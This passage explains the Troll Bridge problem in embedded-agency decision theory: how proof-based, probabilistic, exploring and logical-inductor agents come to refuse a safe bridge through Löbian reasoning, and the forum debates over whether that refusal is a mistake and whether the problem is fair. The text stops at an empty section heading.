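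The evidence is also stronger in Troll Bridge than in the Smoking Lesion problem. Some people without the lesion smoke, so an EDT agent would smoke if it enjoyed smoking enough. In Troll Bridge, the correlation between the fault and crossing is perfect from the agent's point of view, as if only people with the lesion ever smoked, so no reward can outweigh it.

Demski argues that EDT and the proof-based agent both refuse to cross because they treat an action as if it were an observation. If the agent saw itself stepping onto the bridge, it would be right to conclude that rule 1 was responsible and that an explosion would follow. It uses the same conclusion to decide whether to step onto the bridge.

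For the proof-based agent, this is only an analogy with EDT, and Demski does not expect it to convince anyone until they have seen EDT itself fail on Troll Bridge. The agent with probabilities is such a case, because rule 3 is EDT. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, which does not have to treat actions as observations. Demski was skeptical for a long time, because CDT would need an account of what causes what in logic, which no one had.

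## Agents that explore and learn

The natural remedy is for the agent to cross at random now and then, whatever it has proved, just as a person who doubted a proof that the bridge would explode could test it by stepping onto the bridge. Experiments like this solve the 5-and-10 problem, because an agent that occasionally takes the $10 learns that it gets $10.

Exploring agents fail at the bridge because the troll counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. It spares an agent whose reason for crossing is that crossing is a good idea, and an agent that crosses on a coin toss has no such reason. In the version of the problem for exploring agents, the troll therefore blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore.

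### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Demski justifies this troll by connecting exploration to the chicken rule in four steps, each a small change from the one before:

1. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action.
2. If P(action) = 0, the agent takes the action.
3. If P(action) < ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01, the agent takes the action.
4. With probability ε, the agent takes the action at random.

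Rules 1 and 2 are equivalent if P gives probability zero to exactly the statements that PA refutes. Rule 3 extends rule 2 to actions whose conditional expectation is defined but unreliable. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), by the forum contributor Diffractor, explains that the expectation is unreliable for rare actions because calculating it means dividing by the action's probability, and dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. An error of 0.001 in the number being divided changes the result by 0.002 if crossing has a probability of one half, but by 1 if the probability is one in a thousand.

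Rule 4 works much like rule 3, except that its randomness comes from outside the agent. Under rule 3, the randomness comes from the agent's own probabilities, because the agent crosses whenever it becomes too sure that it won't.

An agent with sound logic never has to carry out the threat in rule 1, but an exploring agent does sometimes cross. Its experience therefore includes crossings in which the troll blows up the bridge.

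Suppose the agent explores on 1% of rounds, tossing a coin on those rounds to decide whether to cross. If it crosses on all the other rounds, it crosses safely 99% of the time and the bridge blows up 0.5% of the time, so its crossings yield about 9.9 on average. If it stays off the bridge on all the other rounds, its only crossings are exploratory, and each yields −10. Either way, the results support what the agent already does. An agent that learned only from these averages could keep crossing forever if it started out optimistic, but an agent that also respects proofs ends up refusing however optimistic it was.

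Garrabrant describes the underlying difficulty in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). An agent that explores can take the same action either by exploring or by choosing it, and the two may have different effects. They can differ in how long the agent's program runs or how easily others can predict the action. At the bridge, they differ in whether the troll acts.

More refined ways of exploring have the same weakness. Some algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of an action that would provide useful information. Diffractor notes that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever this bonus exceeds some threshold. Diffractor at first made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent randomly picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This method has no separate rule for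 exploring. A commenter objected that it still randomizes, and Diffractor conceded that a troll could punish any crossing made when crossing was not the highest-ranked action.

### The proof for an exploring agent

Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, it explores with probability ε, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the same rules as the earlier agent that uses probabilities, including the chicken rule, except that it breaks ties at random.

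The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent. As before, P respects logic and PA can prove this. Let E be the statement "cross → U = −10" for one particular round. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □E: PA proves that crossing on this round yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on this round.
3. If PA is inconsistent, the bridge explodes, by the troll's rule.
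4. If PA is consistent, the conditional expectation is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, because P respects the proofs of both payoffs. The agent did not cross because crossing looked better.
5. The agent did not cross because of the chicken rule either. It knows that it might explore, so P(cross) is at least ε/2.
6. The only remaining explanation is that the agent was exploring, so the bridge explodes in this case too.
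7. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

The same argument applies to every round. The agent refuses to cross except when it explores, and every exploratory crossing ends in the explosion that the theorem predicted, so its experience gives it no reason to doubt the theorem.

An agent with these beliefs starts out knowing everything that PA proves, so it has nothing to learn about logic. Demski turns to logical inductors to see what happens when an agent discovers the proof partway through.

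### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the results of long computations and the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm often recognizes patterns among the true statements long before it could check them one by one.

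The algorithm simulates a betting market whose traders are computer programs. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. Each day a theorem prover publishes more proofs, and the algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of a proved statement must therefore approach $1, though not necessarily at once.

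An agent facing a sequence of decision problems can use these prices as its beliefs. On problem n, it uses Pₙ, the prices on day n, to choose the action with the highest conditional expectation. The agent on problem n tries to do well only on that problem. Later agents have had more computing time and can learn from what happened to earlier ones.

This agent has to explore, even in the 5-and-10 problem. Garrabrant imagines a trader who starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. This trader can control the price, so the agent takes the $5. The bets only count if the agent takes the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round. If the agent sometimes explores by taking the $10, the trader loses those bets, and the agent eventually takes the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

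The agent can decide when to explore by using a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "today's market gives this sentence a probability below ε". Traders could profit by buying the sentence if its price stayed below ε, because it would be true every day, or by selling it if its price stayed above ε, because it would be false every day. The price therefore settles near ε, and no fast program can reliably predict when the agent will explore. This is a version of rule 3 in Demski's chain.

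Demski claims that an agent of this kind eventually refuses to cross the bridge. It may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, but it stops when it finds the Löbian proof. Demski found this more frustrating than the earlier cases because the agent gives up a habit that has been working. In the 2019 post, Demski leaves out the proof for logical inductors, saying only that it is somewhat more complicated than the one for the agent that respects logic perfectly.

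### Choosing a policy early

If the trouble begins when the agent finds the proof, making the important choice before then might help. Demski had already examined a design that does this, although its original purpose was different.

Random exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem the payoff depends on what the predictor expects, so the agent needs to know what happens when it acts predictably. In *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017), Demski suggested making decisions in two stages. An early state of the market chooses a policy, which is a rule for using a later state of the market to choose the action. Others with as much computing time as the later state can work out which policy the early state chose.

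Demski developed this into a full design that December, writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Let f(n) be a number much smaller than n, such as log n. On problem n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the market until day f(n) and finds the policy with the highest expected payoff at that day's prices.
2. It adopts this policy, unless it is exploring, in which case it adopts a policy at random.
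3. It runs the market until day n, feeds the prices Pₙ into the policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, then on problem 1,048,576 the market has run for only 20 days when it chooses the policy. At that stage, n may be too long for the market to have priced any statement about it. The early market therefore estimates the payoff for an unspecified problem x with f(x) = f(n), and the policy then handles the actual n.

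The design handles several problems that simpler agents get wrong. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing time than the predictor, so it can work out whether the box is full before it chooses. An ordinary agent sees that its choice can no longer change the contents, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. But if the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can work out the policy and respond to it, so the early market favors taking one box.

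Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" that gives no insight, because its success depends entirely on choosing f well. The early market must have run long enough for its prices to be sensible, but not so long that they already reflect information the agent would do better to ignore.

### Why an early choice doesn't save the agent

The 2017 version of the bridge has different payoffs: 10 for a safe crossing, 5 for the stream and 0 for an explosion. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses while exploring, whether or not PA is consistent.

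Let E(n) be the statement "if the agent crosses on problem n, the payoff is 0". Demski's sketch, based mainly on Eisenstat's ideas, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the theorem prover has proved E(n) by day f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on problem n.
3. Either the agent was exploring, or the policy that the early market preferred told it to cross.
4. If n is large enough, the early market's prices reflect the proof of E(n). They favor a policy that takes the stream for 5 over one that crosses for 0.
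5. So the agent was exploring, the bridge explodes, and the payoff is 0.
6. It follows that, for all sufficiently large n, if the theorem prover has proved E(n) by day f(n), then E(n) is true.
7. The agent can go through this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, it concludes that E(n) is true for all sufficiently large n.
8. The early market can check whether n is large enough by checking whether its own prices are close enough to consistent. From some point on, it chooses policies that stay off the bridge.

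A smaller f(n) only delays the failure at the bridge, although in the other problems a slower-growing f does let the agent ignore more of what it will later know. The agent at first chooses its policy before the market has taken in the proof, but as long as f(n) keeps growing, it eventually reaches the day on which the market finds the proof. The delay can be enormous. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and the proof takes 1,000 days to find, the proof does not affect the agent's choice until about problem 10³⁰¹.

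In a later comment, Richard Ngo suggested a further stage, in which the market on day f(f(n)) decides how to use the market on day f(n). This stage also runs longer and longer as n grows, so it would not prevent the failure if Demski's argument is right.

### How solid the sketch is

Demski wrote in 2017 that the sketch had not been checked in detail and that its oversimplifications were Demski's rather than Eisenstat's. The two riskiest steps are the use of Löb's theorem at line 7 and the claim at line 4 that prices follow proofs.

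Line 7 needs a form of Löb's theorem with a limit on the proof search, such as Critch's, which requires the limit to grow faster than log n. Demski's example, f(n) = log n, grows too slowly. The sketch can probably avoid this difficulty, because the early market reasons about an unspecified problem x with f(x) = m, where m is the day on which it chooses. A single statement of about log m characters can express the harmful theorem for all such problems, and a prover that has been running for m days can handle far longer statements.

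*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that the bounded theorem holds if the resources needed to confirm a given proof are polynomial in the proof's length, meaning bounded by a fixed power of that length. They need not be proportional to it.

Line 4 is more doubtful. In a comment on the 2017 post, Paul Christiano wrote that he did not believe the Troll Bridge argument and warned that one has to be very careful about both "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem. As a test, he asked what would happen if a trader who started with 90% of the market's wealth tried to make the agent cross.

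The test matters because line 4 assumes that a proof of E(n) would lower the price of a safe crossing. A rich trader might keep that price up despite the proof. The agent would then cross, the bridge would hold, and E(n) would be false. In that case PA could not prove that a proof of E(n) makes E(n) true, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

Demski replied that in a market where prices jump to 100% or 0% as soon as the theorem prover proves or disproves a statement, the trader would lose everything once the prover began to prove that crossing was bad. Demski expected much the same from an ordinary logical inductor, whose prices move quickly toward what has been proved but don't jump there at once, though he granted that this difference might block the argument.

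### A market that might cross

Diffractor examined Christiano's test in *Passing Troll Bridge* (February 2018), with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying off the bridge and 0 for an explosion. The answer depended on small details of how the market limits its traders.

The market whose prices jump as soon as a proof appears probably refuses to cross, as Demski said. A commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that a market that jumps this way and respects the basic rules of logic gets Garrabrant's 5-and-10 problem right. Making the agent's beliefs follow proofs more closely would therefore help it on the 5-and-10 problem but make it do worse on Troll Bridge.

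The ordinary logical inductor also appears able to fail, for a reason that Diffractor had not expected. Each trader has a budget, and the market scales down any trade that could cost the trader more than that budget in some world compatible with the proofs so far. Once the theorem prover has proved a statement, shares in it pay out in every remaining world. Buying them carries no risk, so the budget doesn't limit how many a trader can buy. A trader with very little money can wait for the proof, name the largest number it can and buy that many shares. This overwhelms the rich trader, and the price follows the proof after all, as line 4 requires.

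Diffractor then designed a market without this loophole. A trader may move only as many shares as its remaining worst-case wealth allows, even if the trade looks riskless. This market is technically not a logical inductor, because a fast trader making rapidly growing bets on proved statements could exploit it. But Diffractor argues that the market keeps every good property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

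Diffractor adds a rich trader called the enforcer to this market. It starts buying shares in a safe crossing when their price drops below 51 cents, and by 50.5 cents it is willing to spend its whole budget. Staying off is worth 0.5, so the agent crosses as long as the enforcer can keep the price up. Traders who want to stop the agent have to sell to the enforcer at 51 cents or less. At 51 cents they lose 49 cents on each share when the bridge holds, and gain 51 cents when it explodes. The bridge explodes only when the agent explores, which is rare, so these traders lose money on average.

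If the enforcer starts with enough money, its opponents should almost never catch up. The agent would then keep crossing forever, except on some of the rounds when it explores. A proof of E(n) would no longer ensure that the agent believed E(n), so the argument for the explosion would fail at line 4.

Diffractor did not fully prove this result. One missing step is to show that a player in an unfavorable game is very unlikely to overtake a much richer opponent. This is a version of the "gambler's ruin" theorem, by which such a player eventually goes broke, and Diffractor was extremely confident that it holds. The argument also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market at least as fast as news of explosions. Otherwise the enforcer could run out of money before its winning bets paid out.

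It still appears to be an open question whether every ordinary logical inductor must eventually refuse to cross. Diffractor found a way for one to fail but did not prove that all of them do. Diffractor also called the successful market "horribly hacky" and expected that a real solution would not need exploration.

Demski makes a related complaint in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent whose beliefs follow logic only loosely may happen to escape the proof, but anyone who bets against those beliefs can make a small profit. Making the beliefs follow logic more closely would improve them by the usual standard, but would again make the agent refuse to cross.

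### When 95% stands in for proof

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports another of Eisenstat's observations about loose beliefs, that Löb's theorem no longer holds in general if □φ means "φ has a probability of at least 0.95" instead of "PA proves φ".

The distribution step, which derives □ψ from □(φ → ψ) and □φ, fails. If φ → ψ and φ each have a probability of 0.95, ψ is guaranteed a probability of only 0.90, which is below the threshold. Each further use of the step can lower the guarantee again. Demski explains this loss in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) and gives an informal reason to expect it in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). A person can be confident that their belief about a claim is accurate without finding the claim likely, for example because they are nearly sure it is false. Löb's theorem would imply that they are also confident in the claim.

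Eisenstat's observation does not help the agents that respect logic. The proofs about these agents apply Löb's theorem to what PA proves, where the theorem holds, and use probabilities only when the agent believes a statement because PA has proved it. An agent that treated a probability of 95% as good enough would avoid the problem only if it could also doubt a statement that PA had proved, as might happen in Diffractor's market.

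The comment mentioned the observation while discussing whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep its exploration rule. Most of what researchers know about such agents comes from settings with proofs, where Löb's theorem affects the results. The chicken rule and exploration currently look closely analogous, but an agent might have good reason to keep one and remove the other.

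## Whether the refusal is a mistake, and whether the problem is fair

A valid proof leads the agent to refuse to cross a bridge that would have held. Readers disagree about whether this is a mistake, and most of the argument took place in the comments on *Troll Bridge*.

### The case for the agent

The forum user Gurkenglas restated the agent's reasoning in a way that makes it look sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea. That proof would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. So if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up, and it should stay off. Demski agreed with this summary and agreed that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he did not find it obviously sane either.

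Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should also expect an explosion, because the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent. On this view, the agent has simply worked out the same fact about itself.

Another commenter argued that supposing "the agent crosses" should work like supposing the axiom of choice. The usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, known as ZF, can neither prove nor refute it, so mathematicians find out what follows from it by adding it to ZF, which gives the system ZFC. The commenter said that PA likewise can neither prove nor refute that the agent crosses. Adding that statement to PA as an axiom gives a theory that proves PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes.

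An agent that needs certainty may also be justified in not crossing. An agent that acted only when it was sure its logic was consistent would never do anything. One commenter thought that such an agent would not be making a mistake, because it would be looking for a certainty that does not exist. This argument defends the proof-based agent's decision, which Demski had not criticized. It is a weaker defense of the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, and it does not apply to the agent that uses probabilities, which can act without certainty.

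### The ball that stops and rolls on

The same commenter imagined how the agent might defend its belief that it can control whether PA is consistent. If the agent saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling at the same time, PA would be inconsistent. People call this impossible only because it is contradictory, and an agent that uses PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent. So PA's consistency depends on what the ball does. It also depends on the agent, because PA is inconsistent if the agent does something that its code implies it will not do. The agent could add that anyone who wants it to think differently should give it a new theory of logic. The commenter was not sure that the agent was right, but did not find this defense obviously worse than Demski's interpretation.

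Demski replied that anyone who offers this defense is confusing the consistency of PA with the consistency of the world. For any statement A, PA proves that A and its negation are not both true. The agent is therefore certain that the ball will not both stop and keep rolling. It is unsure only about □⊥, the claim that PA proves a contradiction. Even at world 0 of the chain used earlier to check the proof, where □⊥ is true, the ball does not both stop and keep rolling.

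The commenter asked what the difference could be for an agent that can reason only in PA, since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement about the ball and its negation. Demski answered that he was looking at the agent from outside PA and assuming that PA is consistent. From that viewpoint, the agent gives every contradiction it recognizes a probability of zero, although it does not know whether PA is consistent. The commenter ended by drawing much the same distinction between the agent's belief that no statement is both true and false and the claim the troll tests, which is about coded proofs.

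Demski had two objections to the agent's reasoning, though he did not find it absurd in itself that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing something PA says it will not do. First, it seemed absurd to him to be certain that the bridge will collapse, especially when the agent, in some sense, believes this only because it believes it. Second, thinking this way leads to poor results. The commenter agreed that the outcome looks bad but was not convinced that the agent had done anything wrong to bring it about.

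A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argued that no one can point to a wrong inference in the agent's reasoning, and that if good reasoning cannot find the mistake, an agent that learns to reason well should also end up refusing to cross. Demski replied that the mistake comes after the proof, when the agent uses the theorem "if I cross, the payoff is −10" to set a low expectation for crossing. This confuses an ordinary "if–then" statement with a claim about what crossing would cause. The commenter answered that a separate notion of counterfactual is only as good as the method for finding the right counterfactuals.

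### Predicting an action and deciding on it

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the agent's counterfactuals are right for an outside observer reasoning about the agent, but wrong for the agent to use when deciding what to do. In the commenter's view, the agent should consider what its action would cause and ignore whatever else the action would imply. Demski agreed that this was the problem he had in mind. The same argument is also an answer to the comparison with ZFC, because adding an action to the axioms is a way of predicting what else is true if the agent takes it.

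Commenters objected more to Demski's complaint that the agent reasons "as if it can control" PA's consistency. Gurkenglas imagined an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise, and asked whether it chooses whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Gurkenglas compared this to a curse that only someone with a damaged soul can cast, but that does not cause the damage. Another commenter objected that the consistency of the logic controls the agent's behavior, not the other way around.

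Demski accepted that the influence runs in that direction. By "control" he meant only that the agent checks what each action implies and chooses on that basis, which is how one would treat something one controls. Defenders of CDT similarly accuse EDT of acting as if correlation were causation, although an EDT agent would not describe itself that way.

The complaint about control does not apply to every version of the problem. If the troll also blows up the bridge when an agent crosses because all its checks have failed, the agent can expect an explosion without reasoning as if it controlled arithmetic. Demski still objects that this agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of its own insanity, and that its argument for this is circular.

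One might therefore forbid an agent from using its action to infer anything about the reasoning that produced it. A commenter tested this ban with a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. The agent could reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that the bridge is safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. The ban would rule out this seemingly sensible argument. The reply was that the agent does not need to mention its own action. Here "the bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability in PA, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem.

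The next suggestion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. The reply was that this equivalence is not enough to justify crossing. If the agent knows that a bridge is unsafe and that it will not cross, it also knows that the equivalence holds, since both halves are false, but it is still right to stay off.

### The queen sacrifice

Demski used chess to show what is wrong with reasoning that goes through "then I must be insane". Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by first moving the queen into danger, and reasons as follows:

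1. Only poor players move their queen into danger.
2. Poor players would not manage to carry out a checkmate in four.
3. So if I move my queen into danger, I will make a mistake later and lose the checkmate.
4. So I will not move my queen.

The player should work out where the move leads before judging it a poor player's move. Otherwise the player might reject a move just for looking insane, even though it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

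Gurkenglas thought the reasoning could be sound. A weak player who has some evidence but no proof that the sacrifice works can sensibly rely on the rule of thumb that such sacrifices usually fail. Demski agreed that the rule can outweigh such evidence, but objected to using it twice. The player may use the rule to judge the move, but should not also treat the imagined move as a sign that later moves will be worse.

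Gurkenglas then described a player whose skill varies from day to day. After a few dumb moves, this player should not rely on playing well for the rest of the day. The player can work this out in advance and be careful with moves that look very good to a weak player but are very bad. In a more detailed version, three subroutines vote on each move, and one simply favors moving big pieces. A gambit might work only if the other two can outvote that one later. The result of one vote is then evidence about the next votes.

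Demski conceded in response that it makes perfect sense to expect more dumb moves after a move that looks dumb, so this inference is not an example of the mistake he had in mind. If the agent at the bridge reasons the same way, its reasoning makes sense too.

Demski still rejected a circular version of the inference, in which the player has no earlier reason to think the move is dumb. The move looks dumb only because bad moves will probably follow it, and they will probably follow only because the move is dumb. He knew of no natural situation in which a player would reason this way. When Gurkenglas asked for a chess-like game in which an agent that needs proofs goes wrong, Demski could only suggest making the opponent the troll. This opponent knows the player well and defeats a certain strategy only if the player adopted it for a dumb reason.

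The dispute then depends on whether the agent at the bridge has an independent reason to think crossing is dumb. The proof-based agent may have one. It cannot know that crossing is safe and never takes risks, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski could imagine deciding that this agent is more like the sensible chess player than the circular one.

He thought the agent with probabilities was completely wrong, because it can take calculated risks and has no prior reason to think crossing is dumb, let alone be certain of it.

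Demski added that he was not endorsing the chess example as an argument for CDT. He had defended EDT against such criticisms elsewhere, and his defenses work for the chess player but not for Troll Bridge.

### Is the problem unfair?

Another response is that the agent may do badly, but only because the problem is rigged. In a comment on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Archimedes doubted that the problem was well posed and compared it to Russell's paradox. That paradox concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which leads to a contradiction whether or not it contains itself. Troll Bridge has no such contradiction, because the rules for the agent and the troll lead to exactly one outcome, in which the agent takes the stream and gets 0.

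Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, made a stronger case in 2018 in *Musings on Exploration*, which discusses the troll that punishes exploration. Appel argued that someone could design a similar troll for almost any agent. The examples come from algorithms for the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance trying out machines against playing the one that seems best. Appel went through Wikipedia's list of these algorithms and found something for a troll to punish in nearly all of them:

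| How the agent explores | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|
| It sometimes acts at random | When the agent crosses at random |
| It overestimates untried actions and now and then returns to rare ones | When either of these rules makes the agent cross |
| It adds a bonus for useful information | When the bonus for crossing is above some threshold |
| A person tries unusual things out of curiosity | When the person crosses just to see what happens |

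Appel would not be surprised if people facing the last troll, without knowing its rule, also learned to stay off the bridge.

Appel came to accept that a troll could punish even Thompson sampling, which had seemed to be the one exception. *Thompson Sampling* (Hartford, 2019) traces the method to a 1933 attempt to find the better of two treatments while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

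Appel's main argument that the problem is unfair is based on a comparison with randomized controlled trials. In these trials, researchers assign treatments by chance so that differences in results come from the treatment and not from whatever made someone choose it. An agent that explores at random gets the same kind of evidence about its own actions. But at the bridge, choosing at random changes the result, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the agent crossed deliberately. Appel thought we should not demand that a method do well on problems that violate an assumption it needs.

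Appel would prefer an agent that experiments only when it does not expect a trap and thinks the information will outweigh any loss, rather than one forced to explore. An agent that keeps trying every action will eventually make an irreversible mistake, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own code with random bits. But Appel did not think Troll Bridge was a good argument against forced exploration.

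The point about experiments applies only to agents that learn by exploring. The proof-based agent and the first probabilistic agent run no experiments, and if PA is sound, their chicken rule never takes effect. So the troll in those versions does not deprive them of any evidence.

### Two tests of a real Troll Bridge

Demski agrees that some trolls are simply unfair. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives two tests for telling them apart from a real Troll Bridge:

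- **The agent refuses whatever it believed at first.** If it stayed off only because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, its refusal would be reasonable.
- **The agent seems to have a way out.** One should feel that it could just cross and all would be well.

The agent that uses probabilities passes both tests. It refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is, and if it did cross because crossing looked best, the bridge would hold.

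A typical reinforcement learner, by contrast, learns from rewards which actions to take, without reasoning about logic. Proofs about its own behavior do not affect it, so it does not need a chicken rule, but it does need to explore. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever this agent crosses in order to explore.

An agent that learns only from its payoffs can keep crossing forever under this troll if it starts optimistic, and stays away if it starts pessimistic, so this problem fails the first test. Demski grants that the problem reveals a weakness in exploration that others can detect, but considers it less severe than Troll Bridge.

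Every learner fails against a harsher troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without a history of successful crossings to justify it. An optimistic agent does no better than a pessimistic one, because it needs a history to cross safely and can only build that history by crossing safely. The problem passes the first test but fails the second, since there is nothing the agent could do to get across. There is nothing wrong with how the agent reacts. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares it to someone who stops putting their hand in a fire after being burned every time.

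These tests answer much of Appel's objection. In Appel's second example, the agent learns to stay off the bridge only if it starts by greatly underestimating the value of crossing, so the example fails the first test. Logical inductors are harder to classify, because it is still unknown whether all of them must eventually refuse to cross.

Demski does not claim that a learner is defective if it fails to respect logic, and he knows of no decision problem on which it would do badly for that reason. But he expects that a highly capable reinforcement learner would reason logically internally, even if its training algorithm contains no explicit logic. One could then ask how that reasoning would lead it to cross the bridge. Training might eliminate any way of thinking that fails at the bridge, which would solve the problem in practice without giving insight into the correct reasoning.

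### What counts as a dumb reason

The troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason", but the exact rule changes with the agent. The commenter chantiel doubted that any single definition could defeat EDT agents and spare others. If a reason is dumb only when it is irrational or comes from the chicken rule, chantiel thought an EDT agent with control over what it thinks about could avoid having such a reason. A broader definition also counts a reason as dumb if the agent expects a good result from crossing when PA proves the result will be bad. chantiel argued that this definition defeats every agent.

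In this argument, the agent can use any notion of counterfactual to estimate what each action would yield. It crosses if its estimate for crossing is higher, or if it has a chicken rule that makes it cross. The only other assumption is that it expects more than −10 from staying off. Let E again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves E and that the agent crosses.
2. If it crossed because of the chicken rule, the bridge explodes.
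3. If not, it expected more from crossing than from staying off, and so more than −10.
4. But PA proves that crossing yields −10. By the broad definition the agent's reason was dumb, and the bridge explodes.
5. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

An agent could escape this argument by expecting a payoff below −10 from staying off the bridge. chantiel thought that belief was silly, and noted that the troll might punish it too.

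This troll is more dangerous than the original, which would have spared an agent that crossed without searching for proofs. Since PA proves E, any agent that expects a good result from crossing has a dumb reason by definition. The bridge would explode if the agent crossed, so the agent is right not to cross, and the problem fails Demski's second test.

Demski replied that this definition begs the question of how an agent should evaluate actions. It assumes that a good agent's expectations must agree with what PA proves, which a defender of separate counterfactuals denies. The only surprise is that the troll also defeats EDT agents, whose expectations agree with PA's proofs.

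Demski sees Troll Bridge as a way to criticize one decision theory at a time, using a definition of a dumb reason made for that theory. The theory's own defenders should agree that the reason looks bad. For example, someone who thinks agents should act on proofs should be troubled by an agent whose logic proves a contradiction. Demski rejected the idea of defining a dumb reason first and then seeing which agents fail.

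He later suggested two checks on a proposed definition. First, the agent itself should regard the property as bad in a wide range of situations. For instance, a proof-based agent would expect its future self to decide badly if PA turned out to be inconsistent. Second, it should seem dumb to us for the agent to stay off the bridge merely because the property might apply. If the troll blows up the bridge when the agent is wrong about how the troll works, an agent that is very confident in its description of the troll should still cross.

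The standard definition does not satisfy some defenders of proof-based decision theory. Demski reports that they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent, so they conclude that the agent's reasoning is not bad and that the problem is unfair. For Demski too, whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

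## Proposals that limit how far the agent reasons

Anyone who thinks the agent should cross has to change the agent so that the proof of an explosion no longer works. Let E again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Löb's theorem applies only if PA can show that a proof of E would make E true. For an agent that weighs its options, a proof would do this in stages:

1. PA proves E.
2. The agent finds the proof and becomes certain of E.
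3. Crossing now looks worse than the stream, so the agent will not cross because it expects a good result.
4. If it crosses anyway, it does so for a dumb reason, and the bridge explodes.

If any stage can fail, a proof of E no longer guarantees E. Most of the proposals below target stage 2. Under them, the agent might doubt the proof, stop thinking before it finds it, forget it afterwards, or never reason by proof at all. Other proposals let the agent believe E but change the counterfactuals it uses to choose.

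### Beliefs that follow proofs loosely

The most developed attempt is Diffractor's modified betting market in *Passing Troll Bridge*. The market caps how many shares a trader can move, so that a rich trader, the enforcer, can keep up the price of a safe crossing even against a proof. Diffractor later explained to a reader that this agent would disbelieve a proof of an explosion if it saw one. The agent would therefore cross safely, which makes E false. A sound theorem prover never proves a false statement, so the agent never has to reject such a proof.

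The cap applies to every proved statement, so it also slows the correction of other beliefs. Suppose a share in a proved statement still costs 99 cents. It is certain to pay $1, so each purchase earns a cent. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can buy without limit, which quickly closes the gap between the price and the payout. Under the cap, the gap closes more slowly, and a trader whose bets grow fast enough can keep profiting from it. The other good properties of logical inductors survive because their proofs don't require traders to make such large bets.

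In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski complains that closing the gap would improve the agent's beliefs by the usual standard but would also make the agent go back to refusing the crossing. He knows of no standard for good beliefs that recommends leaving the gap open, so the advice is to avoid sure losses in general but "hang loose in this one case". He would find the approach more attractive if someone had a principled reason for the exception.

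In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, questioned the standard itself, asking why an agent should care that traders could exploit its beliefs if nobody can make those trades in its environment. Kosoy thinks that standards for belief should come from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but replied that arguments about exploitable bets had led to many principles that are appealing for other reasons. He would welcome a formal link between the two kinds of standard. At the bridge, Kosoy's view seems to favor looseness, because the agent would lose cents only in hypothetical trades but would actually receive the payoff of 10.

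Diffractor's post also suggests that following proofs closely could cause trouble in other problems. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof can override every other bet, so a proof about an action can determine whether the agent takes it, as spurious proofs do in the 5-and-10 problem. Diffractor strongly suspected that someone who controlled the order in which proofs arrived could get any given logical inductor to settle on either the $5 or the $10 bill.

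The modified market still works only if the enforcer starts out rich. The enforcer begins trading only after a certain day, once the market's prices fit together well enough for its bets to control the expected payoff. If the richest trader bet against crossing instead, experience would not correct it, because the agent would cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge each time it did.

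### Agents that make mistakes

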